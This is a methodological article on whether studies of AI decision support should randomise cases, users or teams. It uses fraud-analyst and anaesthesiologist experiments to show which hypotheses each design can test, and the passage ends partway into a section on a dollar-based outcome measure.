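# Randomising Transactions or Users in Studies of AI Decision Support

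## What is randomised and what is compared

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. To test whether it improves decisions, researchers run experiments that randomly assign which people get the help, or which cases they get it on. For example, an online merchant testing whether explanations help its fraud analysts can randomise transactions, so that every analyst sees explanations on some transactions and not on others. It can also randomise analysts, so that some always see explanations and the rest never do. Even with the same screens and the same number of transactions, the two experiments need very different numbers of analysts and support different conclusions.

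In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with a large e-commerce company whose model gives each transaction a fraud score between 0 and 1000. The company's system approves most transactions below 500 and declines most above 617 without human review. Analysts review the transactions in between. They see the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history, and they approve the order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The explanation of a score is a list of the six features that affected it most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green.

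An arm is one of the conditions an experiment compares. The merchant can choose from three: the transaction data alone, the data with the score, and the data with both the score and the explanation. A control is an arm that serves as the baseline for another arm, and which arm should be the control depends on the question.

### The score-only control

If the merchant wants to know whether the score helps, it compares data plus score with data alone. If it wants to know whether the explanation helps, data alone is the wrong baseline, because the analysts in the explanation arm also have the score. The incremental effect of the explanation is the difference between showing score plus explanation and showing the score alone. Writing P for average performance in an arm:

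P(explanation) − P(data) = [P(score) − P(data)] + [P(explanation) − P(score)]

A study without the score-only arm measures the combined effect of the score and explanation but cannot separate the effect of the score from that of adding the explanation. Suppose analysts decide 70% of transactions correctly with data alone and 80% with score and explanation. The score could account for all ten points. The explanation could even have lowered accuracy, if the same analysts would have reached 83% with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore use their score-only arm twice, as the treatment when they test the score and as the control when they test explanations.

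An older study of anaesthesiologists lacked that arm. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017 preprint, journal article 2018), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues built Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous drop in blood oxygen, and displays the factors behind each prediction. Five practising anaesthesiologists looked at replays of recorded operations and estimated how far each patient's risk was above or below normal. Each had 198 tasks set at the start of an operation and 523 set during one. The researchers scored the estimates by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With Prescience, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 on the tasks set at the start of an operation and from 0.66 to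 0.78 on those set during one.

Those large gains are good evidence that the risk figure and explanation together helped these five doctors predict. As Amarasinghe and colleagues object, they are not evidence about the explanations, because no doctor saw the risk figure without its explanation. Prescience on its own reached 0.83 and 0.81, better than the doctors who had its help, so a doctor who ignored the explanations and copied the risk figure would have beaten the assisted average. Lundberg and colleagues also remark that when the doctors moved their estimate away from the system's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The risk figure alone may therefore account for all of the gains. It is also possible that doctors would have distrusted a figure without reasons attached, in which case the explanations contributed to the gains. An arm in which doctors saw only the risk figure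 would have distinguished between these possibilities.

### Three levels of randomisation

Suppose the merchant has chosen the right two arms to compare, score alone (S) and score plus explanation (E). It has four analysts in two teams and eight transactions for them to judge. The table shows one possible random assignment under each of three schemes.

| Analyst | Team | Transactions | Transaction-level | User-level | Cluster-level |
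|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | 1, 2 | E, S | E, E | S, S |
| Ben | North | 3, 4 | S, S | S, S | S, S |
| Chloe | South | 5, 6 | E, E | S, S | E, E |
| Dev | South | 7, 8 | S, E | E, E | E, E |

Transaction-level randomisation (also called instance-, case- or decision-level) assigns each case to an arm, so one person works in several arms. User-level randomisation (also called participant- or decision-maker-level) assigns each person to an arm, and that person judges all their cases in it. Cluster-level randomisation assigns whole teams or sites to an arm together.

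Every scheme in the table yields four decisions with an explanation and four without. The schemes differ in what they randomise: eight transactions, four analysts or two teams. If the explained decisions are better in the last column, the explanation may be the reason, or South may be the stronger team. The user-level column has the same problem to a lesser degree, because each condition has two analysts. Transaction-level randomisation mostly avoids it, because analysts serve as their own comparison. Ben received no explanations here and Chloe received one for every transaction, but such imbalances even out over hundreds of transactions. This makes the design attractive for studies with few experts. Amarasinghe and colleagues had three analysts, too few to randomise people, so they randomised transactions.

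Randomising whole teams looks inefficient by this measure. Researchers accept it mainly because colleagues talk to each other and look at each other's screens, and because a hospital may only be able to switch a tool on for an entire ward.

Crossover designs combine features of randomising transactions and randomising users, so a reader has to check exactly what was randomised. Lundberg and colleagues, for example, divided the prediction tasks into two sets of similar size and randomly assigned doctors to two groups. Group A had help from Prescience on the first set and group B on the second, so every doctor worked both with and without help. Three doctors from group A and two from group B finished.

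### Who gets the help and where the outcome falls

These experiments involve three units: the one researchers randomise, the person who receives the assistance, and the person or thing whose outcome they measure.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the unit of assignment, the recipient of the assistance and the subject of the outcome were all different. One judge decided whether to detain people before trial, and saw an algorithmic risk score only for cases with an even case number. The unit of assignment was the case, the judge received the assistance, and the outcome was whether the defendant committed a new offence. In the merchant's experiment, the unit of assignment is the transaction or the analyst, depending on the design. The analyst receives the assistance,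 and the outcome is whether the transaction turns out to be fraudulent or legitimate after the analyst has ruled on it.

Confusing the units leads to mistakes about the size of a study. Three analysts who judge 3,000 transactions produce 3,000 outcomes, but the sample of people who received help is only three. In the anaesthesiology study, Lundberg and colleagues reported p-values below 0.0001 for the benefit of assistance, which they calculated by resampling the tested time points. The p-values therefore account for uncertainty about other moments in surgery with the same five doctors, but not for uncertainty about other doctors.

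The difference between who receives the intervention and whose outcome is measured also matters when a trial finds no effect. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the example of an alert shown to a physician and meant to benefit a patient. The alert can affect the patient only through what the physician does. If patients fare no better, the information may still have been sound, and the problem may be that physicians found the display easy to ignore.

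### The no-interference assumption

A simple comparison of arms in a transaction-level study rests on an assumption that statisticians call no interference. In plain words, what the screen shows for one case must not affect the decision on any other case. If Z₁ to Z₈ record whether each of the merchant's eight transactions came with an explanation, and D₅ is the decision on the fifth, the assumption is that

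D₅(Z₁, …, Z₈) = D₅(Z₅)

so that only the fifth transaction's own arm counts.

This assumption can fail when an analyst learns from a few explanations that a certain mismatch of addresses is suspicious, then looks for that mismatch on later transactions, with or without an explanation. Raji and Liu call the assumption questionable because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score on only some cases may ignore it, or may infer a pattern from it and apply that pattern to the cases without a score. Either habit would tend to make the arms look more alike than they would under full deployment, so the experiment would measure the effect of a partial rollout rather than the complete one the court wants to know about.

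User-level randomisation requires a weaker assumption. Wang and Baiocchi assume only partial interference, under which a person's decision may depend on everything that person has been shown so far but not on what other people were shown. Ana's earlier explanations can shape her later decisions without compromising the comparison, because Ana stays in one arm throughout. If Ana tells Ben what she has learned, the comparison is again compromised. Cluster-level randomisation allows for this too, provided people in North do not talk to people in South. Each move from cases to people to teams relaxes the assumption but leaves fewer units to randomise. The size of the carry-over from earlier cases in practice is an empirical question.

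### Experts, lay people and proxy tasks

The number of people available depends heavily on what researchers ask them to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three kinds:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts domain experts, people who do the task professionally, to work on the real task or on a shortened version of it.
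- Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part. In forward simulation, for instance, the participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. Researchers compute some formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features a model uses.

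Evaluations that use formal proxies involve no people, so there is nobody to randomise. Doshi-Velez and Kim see a proper use for each kind of evaluation. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand under severe time pressure, and formal proxies suit a class of models that human experiments have already validated.

A proxy task is a poor way to answer the merchant's specific question, though. Fraud analysts don't need to guess the model's score, because it is on their screen. The longer preprint of the fraud study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which performance at forward simulation did not predict whether the explanations helped people with an actual decision task. The preprint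 lists four requirements for a test of real-world usefulness: the real task with measures that match the organisation's goals, real data, real users, and an inference strategy that can isolate what the explanation adds. The anaesthesiology study used practising doctors and records of real operations, but it did not meet the last requirement.

The kind of evaluation and the level of randomisation are in principle separate choices. A researcher could randomise transactions among 500 crowd workers, or randomly assign 500 radiologists to study arms. In practice, the two choices influence each other. Lay participants are cheap and plentiful, so randomising users is easy, while a team that insists on experts may find only a handful and randomise transactions instead.

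### How common each design is

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from 246 papers dated January 2023 to June 2026. Of these, 189 (69.0%) randomised decision-makers, 52 (19.0%) randomised decisions and 11 (4.0%) randomised clusters of decision-makers. Another 21 did not randomise but had people do each task first without help and then with it, and one trial did not specify its method. Trials that randomised decision-makers had a median of 100.5 people and 25 decisions per person. Trials that randomised decisions had a median of 27.5 people and 51.2 decisions per person, and the smallest of these had one participant.

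The 69% includes 65 crossover trials, in which each person worked under more than one condition, in random order. Only 124 trials, or 45% of the total, assigned individuals to a single arm for the whole study. The crossover trials, the decision-level trials and the 21 trials without randomisation together make up about half of all the trials, and in these the same people worked both with and without help.

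These counts come from a preprint of a rapid review that used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to run the search, screen the papers and make a first extraction of the data. Wang then checked and corrected the extracted data by hand. She removed 43 of the 289 papers that Elicit had included and made 64 corrections to the unit of randomisation alone. Her checks are reassuring about the trials in the table, but any relevant paper that Elicit wrongly screened out would still be missing.

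The shares also cover more than tests of explanations. The review included only trials that compared assisted with unassisted decisions, so it would have excluded a study that compared explanations only with a score shown alone. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written vignettes, and just over half concerned medicine. In every trial at least one participant got help more than once, yet only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the help stopped.

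## Which hypotheses each design can test

"Explanations are useful" is too vague for an experiment to confirm or refute. A testable version has to name the outcome, the comparison, the time of measurement and the people it covers. Here are two versions for the merchant:

- The merchant's three analysts decide a transaction faster when they see the score with its explanation than when they see the score alone.
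- Fraud analysts in general make more correct decisions after ten weeks of explanations on every transaction than after ten weeks with the score alone.

A manager could mean either of these by "useful", and one could be true while the other is false. The merchant could test the claim about speed with its three analysts and enough transactions. It would need many analysts to test the claim about ten weeks, and some of them would have to work the whole ten weeks without explanations.

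### Naming the outcome

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out what researchers must specify before they can judge anyone's decisions: an uncertain state (the order is fraudulent or legitimate), a set of actions (approve or decline), information that bears on the state, and a scoring rule that gives each action a value in each state. Participants must also know the scoring rule. Otherwise they have to guess what counts as a good decision, and their guesses will differ.

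Whether an explanation appears to improve analysts' decisions can depend on how those decisions are scored. Suppose approving a fraudulent order costs the merchant three times as much as declining a legitimate order of the same value. An analyst who sees a 40% chance of fraud should decline, because the expected cost of approving is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while that of declining is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A researcher who only counts correct decisions will mark that choice wrong six times out of ten. An explanation that led analysts to make more such choices would save the merchant money but lower the analysts' measured accuracy.

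Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about people's shortcomings. Only 10 of those 39 included a condition in which participants had enough information to work out the best decision.

Outcomes other than correctness need the same care. Amarasinghe and colleagues hypothesised that explanations make analysts more confident. They asked the analysts to rate their confidence, but tested the hypothesis on the share of transactions that analysts referred to a senior colleague. That share matters to the merchant however confident the analysts say they are, because every referral takes up a senior colleague's time.

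### Four effects of repeated assistance

The time of measurement matters because people change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that differ in the assistance a person had on earlier cases and has on the current one. In their formulas, N people each decide a series of cases. Dᵢₜ is person i's decision on case t, and Yᵢₜ is the resulting outcome. The list in brackets records whether the person had assistance (1) or not (0) on each case up to case t, which comes last.

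The global effect compares people who have had assistance on every case with people who have never had it:

τₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 1)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0))]

An organisation that is deciding whether to switch a tool on for everyone wants to know this effect.

The immediate effect is the effect of receiving assistance for the first time, on case t:

δₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 1)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0))]

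The habituation effect compares people who have had assistance all along with people who receive it for the first time. Both groups have assistance on case t, so only their past differs:

Δₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 1)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 1))]

The skilling effect compares people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it. Neither group has assistance on case t:

λₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(1, …, 1, 0)) − Yᵢₜ(Dᵢₜ(0, …, 0, 0))]

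A negative skilling effect means people now decide worse on their own than if they had never had the tool, and a positive one means they learned from it.

Wang and Baiocchi wrote these definitions for algorithms that recommend a decision, so 0 means no assistance. To apply them to explanations, a researcher has to redefine 0 as the score alone and 1 as the score plus an explanation. Everyone in the comparison is then equally used to the score. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same baseline in its formal model of an explanation's value.

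Suppose the merchant has enough analysts to form four groups at random. After ten weeks it compares their decisions on the same day. The figures are invented.

| Explanations in the past ten weeks | Explanation today | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 80% |
| None | Yes | 78% |
| On every transaction | Yes | 83% |
| On every transaction | No | 81% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 80 = −2 points, perhaps because an unfamiliar list of features distracts people. The habituation effect is 83 − 78 = +5 points, the gain from practice. The global effect is 83 − 80 = +3 points, which is the sum of the other two:

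global (+3) = immediate (−2) + habituation (+5)

The identity holds for any figures because the result for analysts who see their first explanation today (78% here) is added in the immediate effect and subtracted in the habituation effect, so it cancels in the sum. The skilling effect is 81 − 80 = +1 point.

A merchant that only tested first use would reject these explanations, although they help analysts who have got used to them. When the immediate effect is harmful but the habituation effect is beneficial, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice before people use the tool on actual cases, or an interface that is easier to learn. When the immediate effect is beneficial but the habituation effect is harmful, people may have come to agree with the algorithm uncritically or started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which, because the two effects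 alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

It would be a mistake to read any change in the global effect over time as habituation. The change from the first case to case t has two parts:

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

Suppose the explanations lowered accuracy by 4 points on the first day. The global effect then rose by 7 points over the ten weeks, from −4 to +3. Practice with explanations accounts for 5 of those points. The other 2 come from the immediate effect, which moved from −4 to −2, perhaps because analysts became better at their job or because the orders changed.

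A trial in which half the analysts always have explanations and half never do would show the 7-point rise but could not separate it into its component effects. It would measure the global effect and, on the first case, the immediate effect, because no analyst has a history yet. To separate the effects, the merchant would need some analysts who get their first explanation in week ten and, to measure the skilling effect, others who lose theirs, as in the staggered designs that Wang and Baiocchi favour.

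### What a transaction-level study estimates

In a transaction-level study, hardly anyone keeps a history of all ones or all zeros. If the merchant flips a coin for each transaction, then by the tenth week every analyst will have seen explanations on about half of the earlier transactions. The difference between explained and unexplained transactions is therefore the effect of one showing on people with that kind of history. Writing h for a history, the study estimates

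average over h of [Y(h, 1) − Y(h, 0)]

where each history counts in proportion to how likely the random assignment was to produce it.

The four invented percentages show how far this can be from the global effect. Suppose an analyst's history is a single earlier transaction and the percentages apply to the next one. Showing an explanation now changes accuracy by 78 − 80 = −2 points if the earlier transaction had no explanation, and by 83 − 81 = +2 points if it had one. A coin flip makes the two histories equally common, so the average effect is zero. One more explanation therefore makes no difference on average in this mixture, but the merchant would be wrong to conclude that constant explanations make no difference, since the global effect is +3 points.

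Showing explanations more often doesn't fully solve the problem. When 90% of transactions come with explanations, the average is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6 points, and it approaches 2 as the share approaches 100%. The global effect is 3 points, measured against analysts who have never seen an explanation and get 80% right. At high shares, the unexplained transactions go to analysts who have learned from earlier explanations and get 81% right, so the average excludes the one-point skilling effect.

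Statisticians who study interference make the same distinction in general terms. In *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026) distinguish average causal effects, which compare fixed conditions such as "everyone treated" and "no one treated", from expected causal effects, which average over a policy for assigning treatment and so make that policy part of the causal question. The two are the same if one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) notes this for its own version of the expected effect. For the merchant, this means that if earlier screens do not affect later decisions, the transaction-level estimate also estimates the global effect.

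Health researchers call much the same design a micro-randomised trial. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, describe HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that repeatedly randomised whether a sedentary person got a suggestion to walk or move. Researchers in this field call the effect of one such prompt a causal excursion effect, because it measures a departure from the trial's own policy. According to *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026), this dependence on the policy is useful to designers, because the sign of the effect indicates whether prompting more or less often than the trial did would improve the next outcome. Similarly, a positive transaction-level estimate gives the merchant a reason to show explanations somewhat more often, but it does not measure the effect of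 showing them on every transaction.

The result can be read exactly as an average over histories if each transaction gets its own independent coin flip. If the merchant instead fixes the number of explained transactions, for example at four out of eight, this reading is slightly distorted. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes this distortion for groups in general. Three of the other seven transactions have explanations when a given transaction has one, compared with four when it doesn't, so explained and unexplained transactions have slightly different surroundings. With 500 out of 1,000, the shares are 499 and 500 out of 999, and the difference will rarely matter.

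When explanations are randomised by transaction, too few analysts will usually have received one every time to estimate the global effect from them. With a coin flip, the chance that ten earlier transactions all came with an explanation is 1 in 1,024, and for twenty it is about one in a million. Karwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under ordinary randomisation, the sample needed to compare fixed conditions can grow exponentially with the number of units that influence each outcome. Wang and Baiocchi accordingly see no straightforward way to estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects from decision-level data without assumptions about how past exposure affects later decisions. A researcher could assume, for instance, that only the most recent transaction matters, but the estimate would then be only as credible as that assumption.

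### Hypotheses about single decisions

A transaction-level study is well suited to testing whether explanations make decisions on a case faster or more accurate, because every transaction brings a new outcome and the merchant can remove the explanation from the next screen. Three analysts are enough to support a claim about themselves, but generalising to other fraud analysts requires many more, whether the merchant randomises transactions or users.

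Transaction-level assignment also suits the hypothesis that explanations help more on large orders, or on orders where the model's score is misleading. Order size and model error vary between transactions, so every analyst sees orders of each kind in both arms. The merchant knows the amount in advance and can randomise large and small orders separately to keep the arms balanced. It can identify the model's errors only once it knows which orders were fraudulent, so past transactions with known outcomes are convenient for this test. Errors may also be scarce. If the score is misleading on 10% of 1,000 transactions, each arm will have only about 50 such transactions.

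*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined AI advice of different quality on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to one of three kinds of AI advice and gave each clinician four patient vignettes, with advice on all but one chosen at random. So they randomised the kind of AI between clinicians and the presence of advice across each clinician's vignettes. They then simulated how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the AI, and used the result to classify the advice on each vignette as good or poor. A clinician whose unaided vignette came last had already seen the AI's advice three times, so the unaided decisions are not quite those of clinicians who never had an AI.

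To learn whether the content of an explanation matters, or only its presence, researchers compare real explanations with placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds of placebo, one listing random features of the transaction and the other listing features irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Both looked like ordinary explanations, so if analysts had done better with the real ones, the content would have been the likely reason. Researchers can randomise the kind of explanation by transaction, but an analyst who repeatedly sees placebos may stop reading explanations altogether. If researchers expect this, they should give each analyst only one kind, which requires more analysts.

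### Whether novices gain more

Amarasinghe and colleagues list transaction-level randomisation among the limitations of their study and say that they did not evaluate "user-level hypotheses". They suggest that larger studies could examine whether less experienced users benefit more from explanations.

They are right that three analysts cannot settle that question. If one of the three is a novice and gains more than the others, the reason could be something about that person other than inexperience. The remedy is to study many users of varied experience, which does not require randomising them. If the merchant had forty analysts, twenty of them novices, it could still randomise transactions, measure the difference in each analyst's results between explained and unexplained transactions, and compare the average difference among novices with the average among veterans.

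This will often be more precise than assigning ten novices and ten veterans to explanations and the rest to the score alone. Suppose that, within each experience group, analysts' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points and the effect of an explanation has a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose also that each analyst decides so many transactions that chance in single decisions hardly matters. The standard error of the difference between novices' and veterans' gains is then about 5 points if the merchant randomises analysts and about 1 point if it randomises transactions, because comparing each analyst with himself or herself removes the large differences in ability. *PLanet* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing experimental designs, gives the same reason why comparisons within a person need fewer participants.

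There is also evidence from real data in another field. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared the two approaches in survey experiments and found similar results, but standard errors were 20% to 58% lower when the same people answered under more than one condition. These figures concern average effects and survey answers, so the reduction for fraud analysts could be larger or smaller.

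User-level assignment is still the better choice if the question is whether novices gain more from long and constant use. If novices also apply what they learn from explanations to unexplained transactions, their performance will rise in both arms, and a transaction-level study will understate how much explanations helped them. In that case, the merchant should randomise analysts separately within the novice and veteran groups.

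Neither design randomises experience. Novices may be younger or work different shifts, and veterans are the people who chose to stay in the job. If novices benefit more from explanations, the merchant has a good reason to show them explanations, but no proof that the benefit will shrink as they gain experience. The merchant should also assign transactions to analysts at random, because otherwise veterans may get harder cases, and the effect of experience could not be separated from that of case difficulty. The same caution applies to large orders, which may differ from small ones in more than their amount.

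The merchant's findings about novices can still be useful without a causal claim about experience. Qian and colleagues treat such characteristics as moderators, which help to decide who should get an intervention and when. To choose whom to help, the merchant needs to know for whom the effect is larger, but may not need to know why.

### Effects that build up in a person

A benefit that appears after weeks of practice depends on an analyst's whole history, so testing for it requires comparing analysts with different histories. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session and so cannot show whether their effects persist. Running a transaction-level study for longer only partly solves this. The merchant could randomise transactions for ten weeks and see whether the gap between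 explained and unexplained transactions widens. But if analysts applied what they learned from the explanations to every transaction, the gap could narrow as they all improved, and the merchant would record their learning as a fading benefit.

The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in their real work they get regular feedback on their performance and on cases they got wrong, which the experiment did not provide. The researchers propose a study in which analysts spend a training period in each arm and get a performance review before making the decisions that the study measures. That would be a fairer test of how analysts use the support once they have had practice. However, if the same analysts went through every arm, they would bring what they had learned in one arm into the next, so a clean test would put different analysts in each arm.

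Testing skill after withdrawal also requires user-level assignment. In a transaction-level study, every analyst receives explanations for some transactions, so there is no comparison group that never had them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, included such a group in large experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension. After sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes, people who had used an AI and then lost access performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. This is a negative skilling effect in Wang and Baiocchi's sense. However, the AI in these experiments helped people solve problems, and an explanation added to a fraud score might have a different effect.

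Research on this question often uses weaker comparisons. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (2024), participants classified images alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their accuracy was similar at the start and end in all six groups, which the researchers took as a lack of evidence for lasting learning. They also mention that participants may have been tired by the time they reached the last task. Tiredness could have hidden a real gain, so the skilling effect is measured by comparing people at the same point in time rather than one person before and after.

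Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found the opposite tendency in two studies with 139 and 111 participants who solved game-like problems. People whose AI assistant explained the current state of the problem later did better on their own, and people whose assistant just gave them the next move did worse. This is a correlation, because the explanations arose during each conversation, and people who ask for explanations might have learned more anyway.

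A researcher who wants to measure the skilling effect of explanations also has to decide what to remove. To isolate the effect of past explanations on decisions made with the score, the merchant takes explanations away from analysts who have had them, leaves the score, and compares their decisions with those of analysts who have had only the score. If the concern is that the whole system might fail, the merchant should also remove the score from both groups, because analysts might manage well without explanations but poorly without a score.

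A transaction-level study cannot test effects on lasting trust or adoption. Suppose the merchant asks its analysts after three months how much they trust the model, or counts how many still consult the score. Each analyst gives one answer, which reflects everything he or she has seen. In a transaction-level study all the analysts have seen a similar mixture of conditions, so the merchant has no two groups to compare. The study can measure whether an analyst follows the score on a particular transaction. Qian and colleagues call this a proximal outcome, one that follows each prompt. Lasting trust is closer to a distal outcome, the long-term result that an intervention is meant to improve.

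Training is the clearest case for randomising people, because its effects carry over to an analyst's later transactions. The merchant has to randomise which analysts take a course on reading explanations, or at least who takes it first. It can still randomise explanations by transaction in both groups and check whether the explanations help trained analysts more. Qian and colleagues describe a similar mixture in a trial of BariFit, a programme to help people keep their weight down after bariatric surgery. The trial randomised some components once per person at the start and others repeatedly.

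### Deployment to a whole team

When a merchant gives explanations to a whole team, analysts can affect their colleagues' work by competing for a scarce resource as well as by talking to them. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of intensive care beds, which fill up if an algorithm leads doctors to transfer more patients. For the merchant, the scarce resource is the time of the senior analysts who take referrals. If explanations lead some analysts to refer fewer orders, seniors have more time for everyone's orders, including those from analysts without explanations.

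If the merchant randomises analysts within one team, the assistance can also help or harm the unassisted analysts, and the comparison misses these effects. The merchant therefore has to randomise whole teams, with several in each arm, because forty analysts in two teams provide only two units of randomisation.

### Hypotheses and designs

The table lists the design needed to test each hypothesis. "Many users" means that a study must include many users, whether or not it randomises them.

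| Hypothesis | What to randomise | Many users? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations make decisions on a case faster or more correct | Transactions | Only to generalise beyond the people tested | Each case gives a new outcome, and a person can switch arms between cases |
| They help more where the model errs or the amount is high | Transactions | Only to generalise | Each person meets both kinds of case in both arms |
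| Real explanations work better than placebo ones | Transactions, or users if nonsense would put people off all explanations | Only to generalise, unless users are randomised | The kind of explanation can change from case to case |
| A single explanation helps novices more | Transactions within each person, or users within each experience group | Yes | Experience differs between people, but each person can still serve as his or her own comparison |
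| Explanations help after weeks of constant use | Users | Yes | The comparison needs people who have gone without explanations for weeks |
| People lose or gain skill once explanations stop | Users, with some losing explanations partway | Yes | The comparison needs people who never had explanations |
| Explanations build lasting trust or adoption | Users | Yes | The outcome belongs to the person and reflects the whole history |
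| Training makes explanations more useful | Users for the training; transactions can be used for the explanations | Yes | Nobody can undo training between cases |
| Deployment improves the results of a whole team | Teams | Yes, in many teams | Colleagues influence each other and share resources |

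## Randomising transactions among three analysts: the fraud-detection experiments

Researchers ran two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed transactions for a large online merchant. Jesus, Bento and colleagues reported the first in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Amarasinghe and colleagues published the second in 2024, after redesigning the test to resemble the analysts' daily work more closely. Four employees of Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company, co-wrote both papers. Both studies randomised transactions, but they reached different results on whether the score makes analysts more accurate. In the 2024 study, explanations slowed the analysts down and did not measurably improve their decisions.

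### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues compared three explainers, programs that estimate how much each feature of a transaction raised or lowered the score a trained model gave it. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the transaction and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in score. SHAP divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory. TreeInterpreter follows the transaction through the model's decision trees and credits each feature with the changes in score at the splits that use it. The researchers displayed the output of all three in the same layout so that analysts would react to the content.

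The analysts judged 1,300 past transactions from the review band, the middle range of scores that the merchant leaves for people to review. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline each one. They saw 200 transactions with data alone, then 200 with the score, then 300 with each explainer.

| Arm | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Mean time |
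|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score, analysts decided about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to about 50%. Adding explanations restored 5.5 to 8.7 of those points.

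Jesus and colleagues chose a significance level of 0.10, at which the fall in accuracy was significant (p = 0.08) but the explanations' gains over the score alone were not. Amarasinghe and colleagues misreport this when they write that the 2021 study found a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations. The gains may still have been real. Jesus and colleagues had sized the explanation arms to have a 90% chance of a significant result (90% power) if the true difference was 15 points. An experiment of that size can easily miss a difference of 5 or 9 points.

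### What the 2024 experiment changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues objected mainly to the artificial fraud rate and to accuracy as the measure of success. They kept the real rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a transaction to a senior colleague as they do at work, and replaced accuracy with a measure in dollars. They also increased the sample to 500 transactions per arm, using only ones the analysts had not seen in the earlier experiment. There were seven arms: data alone, the score, the score with each of the three explainers (for SHAP, they used TreeSHAP, a version for tree models), and the score with each of two placebo explanations.

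With three analysts and seven arms, user-level assignment would have left at least four arms empty. It would not have worked with two arms either. If one analyst sees explanations and the other two don't, there are only three possible assignments. Even if explanations had no effect, the fastest analyst would be assigned to the explanation arm one time in three, so no result could reach a significance level of 0.10. This was a practical worry because one analyst was much faster than the other two.

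The researchers tested five hypotheses:

- **H1:** The score improves analysts' performance compared with data alone.
- **H2:** Explanations improve performance compared with the data and score. This was the main hypothesis.
- **H3:** Explanations make analysts more confident, so they escalate fewer transactions.
- **H4:** The effect of explanations depends on the explainer.
- **H5:** Placebo explanations work less well than real ones.

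All five concern decisions on single transactions, so assigning transactions to arms is a sensible way to test them.

The two placebos for H5 were random features and irrelevant ones. The random features came from the model's own well-honed set, so almost any six of them looked plausible. The irrelevant features were true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the card number or the number of cents in the price, and they looked implausible. In both placebos, features were coloured red or green at random. Amarasinghe and colleagues mixed the two arms so that analysts would not face a long run of obvious nonsense and change how they worked.

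Even a meaningless explanation can appear to help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Performance improved in all three explanation conditions, including one that highlighted words at random.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their dollar measure Percent Dollar Regret (PDR). It is the revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Writing v for the value of an order:

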